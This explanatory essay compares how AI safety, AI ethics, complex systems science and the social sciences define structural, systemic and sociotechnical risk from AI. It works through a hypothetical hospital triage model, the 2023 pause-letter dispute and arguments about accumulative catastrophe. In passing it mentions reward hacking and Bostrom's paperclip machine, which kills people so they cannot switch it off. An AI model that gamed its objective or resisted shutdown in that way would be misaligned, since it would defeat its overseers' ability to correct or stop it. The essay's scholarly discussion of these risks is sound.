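# Collaboration between AI safety, AI ethics, complex systems science and social science on structural risk from AI

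## The research communities and the harms they study

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is risk that arises from how AI changes incentives and relations between people, firms and governments, even if no one misuses the technology and no system malfunctions. For example, if a country's companies no longer needed workers and its government no longer needed workers' taxes, the government might treat its citizens worse, even if every AI system worked as its owner wished. Definitions of structural risk vary by field. Several research communities study these harms: AI safety, AI ethics, complex systems science and the social sciences, chiefly economics, political theory, sociology, and science and technology studies (STS). They publish in different places and seldom write papers together, and they disagree about whether they should work together on papers.

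### AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety is the research community concerned mainly with severe harm from highly capable AI, including loss of human control. In a 1960 essay quoted by Tech Policy Press in *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly efficient machines were bringing "the dominance of the machine" closer. Today's field owes more to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines more intelligent than people as a threat to human existence. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) credit a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning that philosophical concern into work for engineers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists five problems, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers never intended, and scalable oversight,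 the difficulty of supervising a system whose work people cannot fully check. The field's central question is how to make a capable system do what people intend and keep it under control. Its researchers trust mathematical results, benchmark scores and red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave.

Much AI safety research developed outside universities, in what Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes as an intellectual ecosystem that researchers built themselves. Ahmed and colleagues' *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies three ideas that brought the community together: effective altruism (a movement devoted to doing the most good with the resources available), existential risk, and AI safety. Members spread these ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

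In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to equating AI safety with existential risk. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found a great deal of work on making models robust to bad data or hostile inputs. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers in data. They see this work as a continuation of the safety engineering developed for aircraft and medicines. Their method favours that result, though, because they searched academic indexes for words such as "safe" and "robust" and, as they acknowledge, left out the online forums where many people worried about extinction debate it. The review therefore shows that an older engineering tradition continues within AI safety, but it is weaker evidence about which tradition sets the field's priorities.

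The meaning of "AI safety" is disputed. The simplest definition would count any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which would include almost all of AI ethics. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find this definition appealing but argue that it doesn't fit how AI safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field.

AI ethics is the research community concerned mainly with fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of deployed AI. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace it to research on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and science and technology studies (STS). Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, note that it gathered momentum once organisations began using AI systems and people began to document the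 harm. Its two main conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society), both date from 2018. Researchers in AI ethics ask whose interests a system serves, whom it harms and who is accountable for that harm. For evidence, they compare how a system treats different groups, and conduct interviews and fieldwork with the people it affects.

According to Roytburg and Miller, if a firm's hiring software rejected women more often than men, an AI safety researcher would tend to look for a badly specified objective, while an AI ethics researcher would look at the history of hiring that the software reproduces on a larger scale. They summarize this difference as control versus justice, which is adequate shorthand, and they think the two complement each other.

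The communities also differ in how much they value some kinds of evidence. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers from across safety, ethics and governance and interviewed 17 of them. The researchers broadly agreed that studies of people produce useful evidence about AI's harms, but those with a technical background tended to value such studies less and to collaborate across disciplines less often. One interviewee complained of an "obsession with a single metric". Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteered for an interview were probably already friendly to studies of people, so the interviews may understate the resistance to them.

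### Complex systems science and the social sciences

Complex systems science took shape in the second half of the twentieth century, when physicists, ecologists, economists and computer scientists began to compare systems with many interacting parts. In 1984, a group of scientists, most of them from Los Alamos National Laboratory, founded the Santa Fe Institute, the field's best-known centre. The field studies why systems behave in ways that nobody could have predicted from their parts alone, such as why a traffic jam forms with no accident ahead, or why a lake absorbs pollution for decades and then turns murky within a season or two. Researchers build computer simulations and collect data on networks, and they judge a model by whether it reproduces patterns seen in the real system.

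Some of this thinking reached AI research through engineering. Bo and colleagues count safety engineering among the roots of both AI safety and AI ethics. In doing so, they cite the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that where parts interact in complicated ways and one failure quickly sets off the next, people should expect serious accidents even if each part is well made.

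Economists have argued about machines and wages since David Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to his *Principles* in 1821. Economists who study AI ask what happens to wages, output and the distribution of income when a machine can do what a worker does. They use formal models and long time series, such as labour's share of national income.

Political theorists start by asking who may hold power over others and on what grounds. They rely mostly on arguments from principles and cases. Political scientists add the comparative history of states, which gives some idea of what has made rulers accountable to the people they govern.

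Sociologists and STS scholars study how people, organisations and technologies shape one another, through historical cases, interviews and fieldwork. Many STS scholars define their work against technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society follows. They also care about interpretation. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, explains why with the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, whatever the state of its accounts. Jedlička expects people's beliefs about AI to have similar effects.

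### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) draws on all of these fields to argue that this loss could lead to catastrophe without deliberate misuse or a system that seizes power. Most other accounts of catastrophe from AI involve one or the other.

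They start by observing that economies, states and cultures give people what they want to a fair degree, and that nothing guarantees this. People secure it partly through explicit acts, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also secure it without trying, because institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. This second source of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

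The mechanism is clearest in the economy. In the United States, labour has received around 60 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. People earn because they are useful, and firms serve them because they have earnings to spend. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people could move to others. Kulveit and colleagues follow the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in supposing that AI could compete with people across nearly all mental work, which may leave displaced workers with no other work to move to. Workers would then no longer receive most of the income. Firms that kept people in charge of decisions would lose ground to firms that did not, so even reluctant managers would feel pressure to hand decisions to AI.

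States also depend on people for taxes, for soldiers and officials, and for everyday compliance with the law. The paper gives the example of rentier states, whose governments live largely on oil or similar revenue and so have less reason to bargain with their citizens. Profits from AI could put many more governments in that position. A government with automated police and armed forces would also have less to fear from soldiers who refuse an order. In culture, harmful ideas have been limited by their need for living human followers, and AI systems that produce and pass on ideas by themselves would weaken that limit.

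Kulveit and colleagues argue that an obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would only shift the problem. Citizens would depend on the state for their living just when the state had stopped depending on them. They might still live comfortably in a growing economy that they no longer control, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to meet their basic needs.

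The claims about wages and purchasing power belong to economics. The link from taxes and consent to political rights belongs to political theory and the history of states. Whether people would notice the change and resist it is a question for sociology and STS. The claim that decline in one institution speeds decline in the others is about feedback, which complex systems science studies. AI safety supplies the forecast of AI that can replace human thinking, along with the word "alignment", which the paper extends from machines to whole societies. AI ethics would add the question of who loses influence first. Kulveit and colleagues say little about this, because they write mostly about humanity as a whole and explicitly set aside whether present institutions are just.

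Nobody has yet tested this argument as a whole, and support for its separate links is uneven. The rentier comparison, for instance, suggests that rulers who need no taxes can ignore their subjects, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. It is an open question whether institutions outlive the dependence that helped create them. The link between competition and the treatment of citizens is also disputed. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes an exchange about it at a July 2025 meeting that Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, helped convene. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, argued that technological competition can push states to cut protections for their own people. Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, used game theory to argue in reply that a stable outcome can preserve citizens' welfare under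 some conditions, such as a contest between only two states.

Jedlička's broader complaint is that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and picture a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Past technologies met organised resistance, and he expects AI to provoke serious conflict well before people lose their influence. He overstates the omission, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, strikes and checks between institutions. But they treat resistance mainly as something that incentives wear down, and they don't explain when movements form or win, though their conclusion needs such an explanation.

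### The dispute of 2023

The tension between AI safety and AI ethics was several years old when newspapers began covering it, after the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and whether they should automate away all the jobs. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed that March, and the total later passed 31,000.

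The letter's first reference was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper critical of large language models. The researchers who wrote it opposed the letter in a reply published on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but said these were overshadowed by hype about "powerful digital minds". They blamed longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to people in the far future, for drawing attention from harms already under way: worker exploitation and mass data theft, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, one of the researchers, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Reuters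 also noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute behind the letter.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published the same day as DAIR's reply, explained that the institute was not asking for a halt to all AI research. This clarified the scope of the pause but did not resolve the dispute, which was about priorities. The dispute intensified in May, when the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined more than 350 others in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023).

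The two sides agreed more about structural harm than their tone suggests. The letter's signatories wrote that decisions about AI must not fall to "unelected tech leaders", and DAIR quoted the line with approval. They disagreed about how much choice society has. The signatories wanted well-funded institutions to help people cope with the disruption that AI "will cause". DAIR rejected the idea that society must adapt at all, and described the race between companies as a series of decisions made for profit. That criticism is a little hard on a letter meant to interrupt the race, but the disagreement is real and close to the one between Jedlička and Kulveit.

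Bristow and colleagues collected the grievances of each side. Critics from AI ethics call the AI safety community homogeneous and say it draws money and attention away from present harms. AI safety researchers reply that these critics dismiss catastrophic risk with mockery rather than argument. Bristow and colleagues find an underlying disagreement about how likely it is that anyone will build AI that people cannot control. They also warn that dividing people into two camps is a caricature, because many hold combinations of views that fit neither. They withheld the names of everyone who had commented on their draft because feelings ran so high.

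### Whether to collaborate, on whose terms, and on what

Some researchers see no need for the communities to work together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, favour what they call critical bridging, in which each side states its disagreements openly and collaborates where it can. But they accept that open confrontation or separate work may sometimes work better, and that a forced synthesis could make both communities lose their independence of thought.

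Researchers who want to work together have to decide whose standards govern the joint work, because economic models, interviews and benchmark scores are evaluated in different ways. Jedlička essentially argues that "Gradual Disempowerment" uses the social sciences only superficially, and a social scientist who joined such a project as a junior partner might well say the same.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to work together on particular problems while keeping their own communities and worldviews. Concentration of power is a promising problem to share, since people in both AI safety and AI ethics were already complaining about it in 2023. The escape of an AI system from human control is much harder to share, because many in AI ethics doubt that the problem exists.

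## What structural, systemic and sociotechnical mean in each field

Researchers working together on a problem can mean different things by "structural", "systemic" and "sociotechnical". All three words refer to something wider than a single faulty machine, and writers often use them interchangeably, but each has its own history and emphasizes a different part of a harm.

A hypothetical case helps show the differences. Twenty hospitals, all short of money, buy the same triage model from one supplier. The model ranks emergency patients by urgency, but it underrates urgency more often for one group than for others. Some patients in that group wait too long and come to harm.

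### Structural risk and structural injustice

The idea of structural risk from AI comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). At the time, most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accident. Misuse meant that "people use AI in an unethical manner", for example by faking a video of a politician. Accidents were "harms arising from AI systems behaving in unintended ways", such as a crash after a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought both labels drew attention to the last step in a long chain of causes. They proposed also looking at "how technology shapes the broader environment in ways that could be disruptive or harmful".

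They describe how AI can change the situation decision-makers face, and how existing pressures can make AI more dangerous. If better data analysis let one state find another's hidden missiles, the second state might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and a war could follow in which no AI system took part. As an example of existing pressures, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared a jerky ride would look bad beside competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

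Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate structure from agency by asking whether the risk would fall much if one person or organisation behaved better. If it would, misuse or accident is a good description, but if the risk would stay about the same, the incentives deserve more attention. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope is so steep than to ask who set it off.

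The hospital example is only partly structural. If one director refused to buy the model, the other nineteen hospitals would still use it and hers would still be short of money, so the pressure to buy is structural. But the supplier alone could reduce the errors at all twenty hospitals by correcting the model. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention "accidental algorithmic bias" as a risk that single companies or countries can deal with. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation much closer to AI ethics, likewise listed discriminatory hiring algorithms under accidental harms in 2023, alongside car crashes.

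Jess Whittlestone and a co-author later noticed that people had begun to treat structural risk as a fixed category and to ask what share of extinction risk fell into it. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, they reply that the question makes little sense, because anyone can look at any risk from a structural perspective. On their account, the Uber crash was partly an accident and partly a result of incentives. The usual short definition is stricter because it leaves out misuse and malfunction. It would exclude the hospital case if the model's errors count as a malfunction. People disagree about whether they do, since an engineer may see a defect where a sociologist sees a model that has accurately learned how hospitals used to treat the group.

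Political theorists were already using "structural" in another sense. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Iris Marion Young describes structural injustice as a condition in which ordinary social processes put large groups of people at risk of domination or deprivation while widening the opportunities of others. Her example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat and cannot find another she can afford within reach of her job. Sandy faces homelessness even though the landlords and letting agents obey the law and most of them treat her decently.

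Zwetsloot and Dafoe focus on the incentives that act on decision-makers, whereas Young focuses on the position of people who have to live with the results. She would start by asking why the patients depend on these hospitals and why they already had less choice than others. A nuclear arms race can be a structural risk even if it singles out no disadvantaged group. Structural injustice can also last for decades without making a catastrophe more likely.

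The philosopher Sally Haslanger brings the word "systemic" into this tradition. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) quotes her view that systemic injustice occurs when "an unjust structure is maintained in a complex system" that reinforces itself and adapts. The hospitals could become such a system. If the supplier trains the next version of the model on records of the delays the first version caused, the new model may classify these patients as able to wait.

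### Systemic risk

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that a whole system fails. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) collect several definitions in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. One of the most cited, by the economist George Kaufman and the lawyer Kenneth Scott, refers to "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". Another, by the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz, describes one event that sets off successive losses "along a chain of institutions or markets". Complexity scientists use the term for any network. Dirk Helbing, a physicist who turned to social systems, contrasts "statistically independent failures" with failures that depend on one another and cascade.

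Dependence between faults can make simultaneous failures much more likely without changing the average number of failures. Suppose that each of the twenty hospitals had bought a different model, and that each model independently had a one in twenty chance of a serious fault in any year. On average, one hospital a year would have a faulty model, and ambulances could take patients elsewhere. If all twenty share a model, the average is the same, but in any year either every hospital has a faulty model or none does. The chance that all twenty fail in the same year rises from practically zero to 5 per cent.

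Hospitals that share a fault fail in a cascade only if one hospital's failure causes the next, as when an overcrowded emergency department sends patients to a neighbouring hospital until that hospital is overcrowded too. Complexity scientists model such cascades. A financial regulator might see no breakdown in a hospital service that treated most patients well but one group badly, however long this continued.

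Hacker and colleagues want a broader concept of systemic risk for AI. They propose four criteria: the scale of the damage, harm to groups that exceeds the sum of individual harms, the difficulty of reversing the damage, and complexity, such as links through which a failure can spread. They argue that large-scale discrimination meets all four, and they count the wide adoption of a single model as one route to systemic risk. Twenty hospitals may be too few to qualify, since Hacker and colleagues look for harm to a substantial part of a group across the European Union (EU). Their standard for links is also looser than the one used in finance. They count stereotypes carrying over from jobs to housing and credit as an interconnection, whereas an economist would want evidence that one loss causes another.

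*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer research institute FOKUS in Berlin, defines systemic risks even more widely, as those that significantly impair a system of people and technology or might do serious damage to "social values, assets or goods". This definition easily covers the hospitals and many other cases. It includes slow erosion as well as sudden collapse, which brings it close to accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms lead to catastrophe.

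Economists look for systemic risk in the connections between institutions, but EU law ties it to the capabilities of individual AI models. Article 3(65) of the EU's AI Act, as Hacker and colleagues quote it, defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, the kind that power chatbots. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale from the model to the products that companies build on it. A model has high-impact capabilities if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

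A model built only for triage therefore poses no systemic risk under the Act, no matter how many hospitals use it. The Act puts emergency triage systems in a separate "high-risk" category with its own duties.

The answer is less clear if the supplier built its product on a leading general-purpose model. It then depends on the word "specific", which Hacker and colleagues read in three ways. On the first reading, the most advanced models must pose a kind of risk that others do not, which rules out discrimination, because older models discriminate too. On the second, the risk must be much higher in the most advanced models. The third covers risks from any ability these models have, even if weaker models share it, so it would include discrimination. Hacker and colleagues would like the third reading but think the Act means the second. If so, severe bias in a new model is not a systemic risk when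 older models are just as biased.

They still conclude that large-scale discrimination qualifies, partly because more people use the leading models and trust them more. This is one of the weaker steps in their argument, because they acknowledge mixed evidence on whether bias grows with model size, and wide use depends on the market, which a less capable model could also dominate.

A Code of Practice from July 2025 covers the companies' obligations. Hacker and colleagues report that, while experts were drafting it, there was considerable tension over whether to concentrate on extreme risks or give fundamental rights equal attention. The Code specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on the list, though providers must still consider fundamental rights when they look for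 other risks. In practice, the EU's "systemic risk" is closer to what AI safety researchers call catastrophic risk than to what economists mean by the term.

### Sociotechnical systems

The term "sociotechnical" comes from the study of work. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, of the Tavistock Institute in London, published a study of British coal mines that had brought in new machinery. Small teams had done the whole job together before the change. The mines then divided the miners into large shifts, each with one task, and the new system did not produce the expected gains. Trist and Bamforth concluded that the machinery and the organisation of the work affected each other so much that managers had to plan them together.

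Safety engineers adopted the same idea. In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) follow the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen and define a socio-technical system by the "complex, dynamic interdependence between its social and technical elements". They found no formula for risk that included this interdependence. The standard formula lists possible accidents with the likelihood and consequences of each. They add a factor between 0 and 2, which is below 1 if the AI system, its operators and the organisation fit together well and above 1 if they fit badly. Poor training, or managers who value speed over safety, would raise it.

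For the hospitals, this would add tired nurses and tight budgets to the calculation. Flehmig and colleagues say what should go into the factor but do not specify the function that combines the inputs, so for now it works better as a checklist than as a measurement. A single factor for the whole system also cannot show whether one group of patients is in more danger than another.

AI ethics starts from that difference between groups. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and co-authors criticise computer scientists who treat fairness as a property of a model. They describe a "framing trap", in which researchers define the system too narrowly. A triage model might have equal error rates across groups, but if nurses overrule it more often for some patients than for others, the triage is still unfair. They also describe a "portability trap", in which people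 move a tool from a setting it suits to one it does not. A supplier could easily make this mistake by testing its model in one city hospital and selling it to nineteen others.

Renee Shelby and co-authors (2023) sort the resulting harms into five groups by their effects on people: representational harms such as stereotyping, allocative harms such as the loss of a job or a loan, quality-of-service harms, interpersonal harms, and harms to social systems. The triage model's higher error rate is a quality-of-service harm, and the resulting loss of treatment is an allocative harm. If members of the group stopped going to hospital because they no longer trusted it, that would be a harm to a social system.

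These authors all study people and technology together, but they disagree about where the system ends. Flehmig and colleagues include the operators and the organisation that employs them. Selbst and colleagues also include the institutions around that organisation and the people its decisions affect.

### The hospital case under each definition

The table divides the case into four parts and shows which definitions cover them.

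| Definition | Cost pressure on the hospitals | More errors for one group | Same model at all twenty | Group's earlier disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | No | Only if someone acted unethically | No | No |
| Accident | No | Yes | No | No |
| Structural perspective on risk | Yes | Only where incentives explain it | Yes, if cost pressure led to it | No |
| Structural injustice | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
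| Systemic risk in finance | No | No | Only if the hospital service might break down | No |
| Systemic risk in complexity science | No | No | Yes, if one failure sets off others | No |
| Systemic risk, four criteria for AI | No | Yes, if large enough | Yes | Partly |
| Systemic risk in the EU AI Act | No | Only if specific to the most advanced general-purpose models | Only under the same condition | No |
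| Sociotechnical, safety engineering | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Sociotechnical, fairness research | Partly | Yes | Yes, if the hospitals differ | Partly |
| Taxonomy of sociotechnical harms | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Structural injustice covers the largest part of the case, but it gives a regulator no clear point at which to step in and an engineer no idea what to repair first. The EU definition covers very little of the case, but officials can check its threshold for computing power before anyone is harmed.

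### The dispute over "safety"

Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has undergone concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's 2016 term for the gradual widening of concepts to do with harm. A concept creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of things, and vertically when they apply it to milder ones. "Bullying", for instance, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression among children and now includes unkindness between adults at work.

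They take their baseline from safety science, the discipline behind safety standards for cars and industrial equipment. It defines a safe system as one "free from, or not causing, unacceptable risk of harm", with harm limited to human health, property or the environment. Against this baseline, they find horizontal creep towards both systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertical creep towards emotional wellbeing, so both sides of the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety have stretched the word. In the hospital case, the baseline covers a patient who dies in the waiting room, but not the unfairness of who waits longest or the distress of a patient whom nobody takes seriously.

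Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the creep is good or bad overall. A wider concept encourages developers to consider more kinds of harm and to state which ones they have dealt with, but it can also overload the field. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from the British government's 2023 AI summit had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson are among those who welcome a broader meaning, and they want safety to cover risks to human rights and democracy.

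Fearnley and Habli show convincingly that people now use the word in many ways. Their case that its meaning has changed over time is weaker, because they compare an engineering definition with recent statements about AI and do not track the word's use year by year. Some of the difference between the two fields may always have existed. Existential risk is also an odd example of a new kind of harm, since extinction would kill people, and safety engineers have always cared most about deaths. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also includes the loss of human autonomy, which is a better example of a new kind of harm.

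Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to adopt the broad definition, which covers all research on preventing or reducing harm from AI, and to stop reserving "AI safety" for catastrophes from future systems or for work that uses engineering methods. They argue that a language model produces hate speech and bomb instructions for the same reason, the text its developers trained it on, and that separating the two topics hides this. They also argue that a field that ranks projects purely by how much harm they would prevent should prevent more harm than one that excludes some projects from the start. They conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

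To the worry that work on catastrophes would lose out, Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented the most harm. They suspect that it would not. Their reply works only if somebody can compare a small chance of disaster with a certain but limited injustice, and the two communities disagree about that comparison. If nobody can make it well, a field with a narrower purpose might achieve more, because its members would at least know what they were trying to do.

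Their definition is broad, but it leaves out questions about power and legitimacy, which they write are "not naturally posed in the language of harm reduction". They also treat justice for people whom AI has harmed as a separate goal. Reducing the triage model's errors would therefore count as AI safety, but the question of whether the hospitals had any right to let a private company's model rank their patients would belong to another field.

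### Which disagreements translation would end

Some of these disputes would end if people replaced the disputed word with a longer description. An economist might deny that the triage model is a systemic risk while Darius and colleagues insist that it is, even though they agree on the facts. The economist means that the hospital service will not collapse, and Darius and colleagues mean that the model damages something society values.

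"Accident" also means different things in different fields. Engineers use it for any harm from behaviour that the designers did not intend. A reader who replied to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* pointed out that lawyers use a finer scale, which runs from intent, through known side effects, recklessness and negligence, to accidents that nobody could have been expected to foresee. If the supplier never checked its error rates for different groups, an engineer could correctly call the result an accident, and a lawyer could correctly call it negligence.

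Other disagreements are about causes. Suppose an engineer and a sociologist accept the same account of the error rates, the contract and the budgets. The engineer expects the problem to end once the supplier retrains the model on better data. The sociologist expects the hospitals to keep treating the group worse, even with another model or no model, because the budgets and the group's position have not changed. To help decide between these predictions, researchers could look at the group's waiting times from before the hospitals bought the model, or follow hospitals that have corrected their models.

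Evidence helps less with disagreements about blame. In a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says that "accident" often implies blame. For example, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing. He says "structural" sounds more as if "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". Many people in AI ethics would reject that implication. DAIR's researchers insisted in 2023 that the race between AI companies was a series of choices made for profit, and they could say the same of a supplier's decision to sell a biased model to hospitals short of money.

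Young holds that people who take part in an unjust process by following normal rules are not guilty as a wrongdoer is, but share a responsibility to change the process. She also allows for ordinary blame where someone has done wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe likewise call for collective action through norms and institutions, but they justify it by the mutual gains from reducing a common risk rather than by what anyone owes to the people harmed. That justification is weaker in the case of the hospitals, because the supplier and the managers may gain very little from fixing a problem that harms almost entirely one group of patients.

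## The case for joint work, and how far apart the fields are

The most ambitious argument for joint work comes from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who treats the harms that AI ethics researchers study and the catastrophes that AI safety researchers fear as stages of one process. On her account, even a researcher who worries mainly about human extinction has reason to spend time on a biased triage model, although the serious harm it does to one group of patients doesn't obviously bring a catastrophe closer.

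### Catastrophe by accumulation

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, compares two routes to an existential catastrophe, by which she means human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. On the decisive route, one abrupt event causes the catastrophe. The usual example is Nick Bostrom's superintelligent machine that tries to make as many paperclips as possible and kills people so they can't switch it off. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, takes catastrophe to mean "a single decisive event" rather than a series of events that are bad in total.

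On the accumulative route, many AI systems each do limited damage, but together they weaken the institutions that help a society recover from shocks. Eventually, a shock that a stronger society would have survived causes collapse.

She takes the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, such as an error by a trading program. It spreads when other programs react, and it grows if their reactions feed back to the first one. Eventually the system may cross a threshold and change abruptly, as a polluted lake does when it turns murky.

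Her illustration is set in 2040. Fabricated evidence is so common that people no longer know what to believe, criminals break into homes through refrigerators and mirrors connected to the internet, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Society survives all this until an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, people riot, and governments that nobody trusts cannot organise a response. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars.

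If this is how a catastrophe might happen, AI ethics has been studying the early stages and AI safety has mostly studied the end. Kasirzadeh calls the separation of social from existential risk "epistemically unsound". She would keep central oversight of the most advanced systems but add a network of bodies that each monitor one sector. These bodies would share their data so that somebody notices when damage in several sectors starts to combine.

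### Testing the premises

The argument depends on everyday harms lasting and adding up. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic and reasonable, so checking them one at a time would reveal nothing wrong, yet after many conversations the user may find it harder to consider any other explanation.

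Li and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from social media, and it is mixed. One study found that people expressed more moral outrage after their earlier expressions of it received positive feedback. Another found that social media use was associated with higher momentary well-being for some teenagers, lower well-being for others, and little or no difference for the rest. Cause is also hard to establish. If heavy users of an assistant are isolated, the assistant may have isolated them, or they may have turned to it because they were already isolated. Li and colleagues therefore treat accumulation in AI use as a hypothesis to test. Even if individuals do change in this way, that would not show that institutions weaken as a result.

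A society also repairs damage, and the argument depends heavily on how fast it does so. Suppose that AI does 5 points of new damage to a country's institutions every year, that the country repairs a quarter of all existing damage each year, and that collapse begins at 50 points. The damage levels off at 20 points, so collapse never begins. If the country repairs only 5 per cent a year, the same amount of new damage each year takes the total past 50 points after about fourteen years.

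Kasirzadeh assumes that the capacity for repair declines as harms build up. In her example, a government increases surveillance, its citizens resist, and it responds with more surveillance. But resistance sometimes wins, as Jedlička pointed out in criticizing Kulveit and colleagues, and a court or an election could then end the surveillance. Her diagram of the accumulative route allows for temporary recoveries on the way to collapse. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that nobody has modelled these feedback loops properly, and she recommends simulating them.

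The argument also depends on the final collapse being permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread everywhere quickly, but it is weak evidence that the world couldn't recover from one. Connections also carry vaccines, loans and food to places that need them.

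Kasirzadeh's argument is also difficult to use to unite the two fields. She counts cyberattacks and AI-designed pathogens among the social risks, though AI safety researchers already study both, and the catastrophe she describes begins with a cyberattack. Discrimination plays a much smaller part, adding to inequality and mistreatment in the background, and most of the chain of events would still happen without it. She accepts that not every social risk has existential implications. Her argument is therefore a good reason to collaborate on manipulation, surveillance and economic upheaval. It offers less to someone who studies triage models, whose work may matter a great deal without affecting whether civilisation survives.

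### A weaker claim and a practical one

Joint work does not require so much. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Ord's idea of a risk factor. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, but need not be a catastrophe itself. A war between great powers is the standard example, since it might push the countries involved to use nuclear weapons.

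Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI systems already in use can be risk factors. For instance, if American officials believe that their country must beat China at AI, both governments may cut safety precautions and find it harder to cooperate on other dangers. This could happen even if neither country ever builds a machine as intelligent as a person. They also discuss surveillance and the power of technology companies over governments. In 2021, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site during a dispute over a law that would have made it pay for news.

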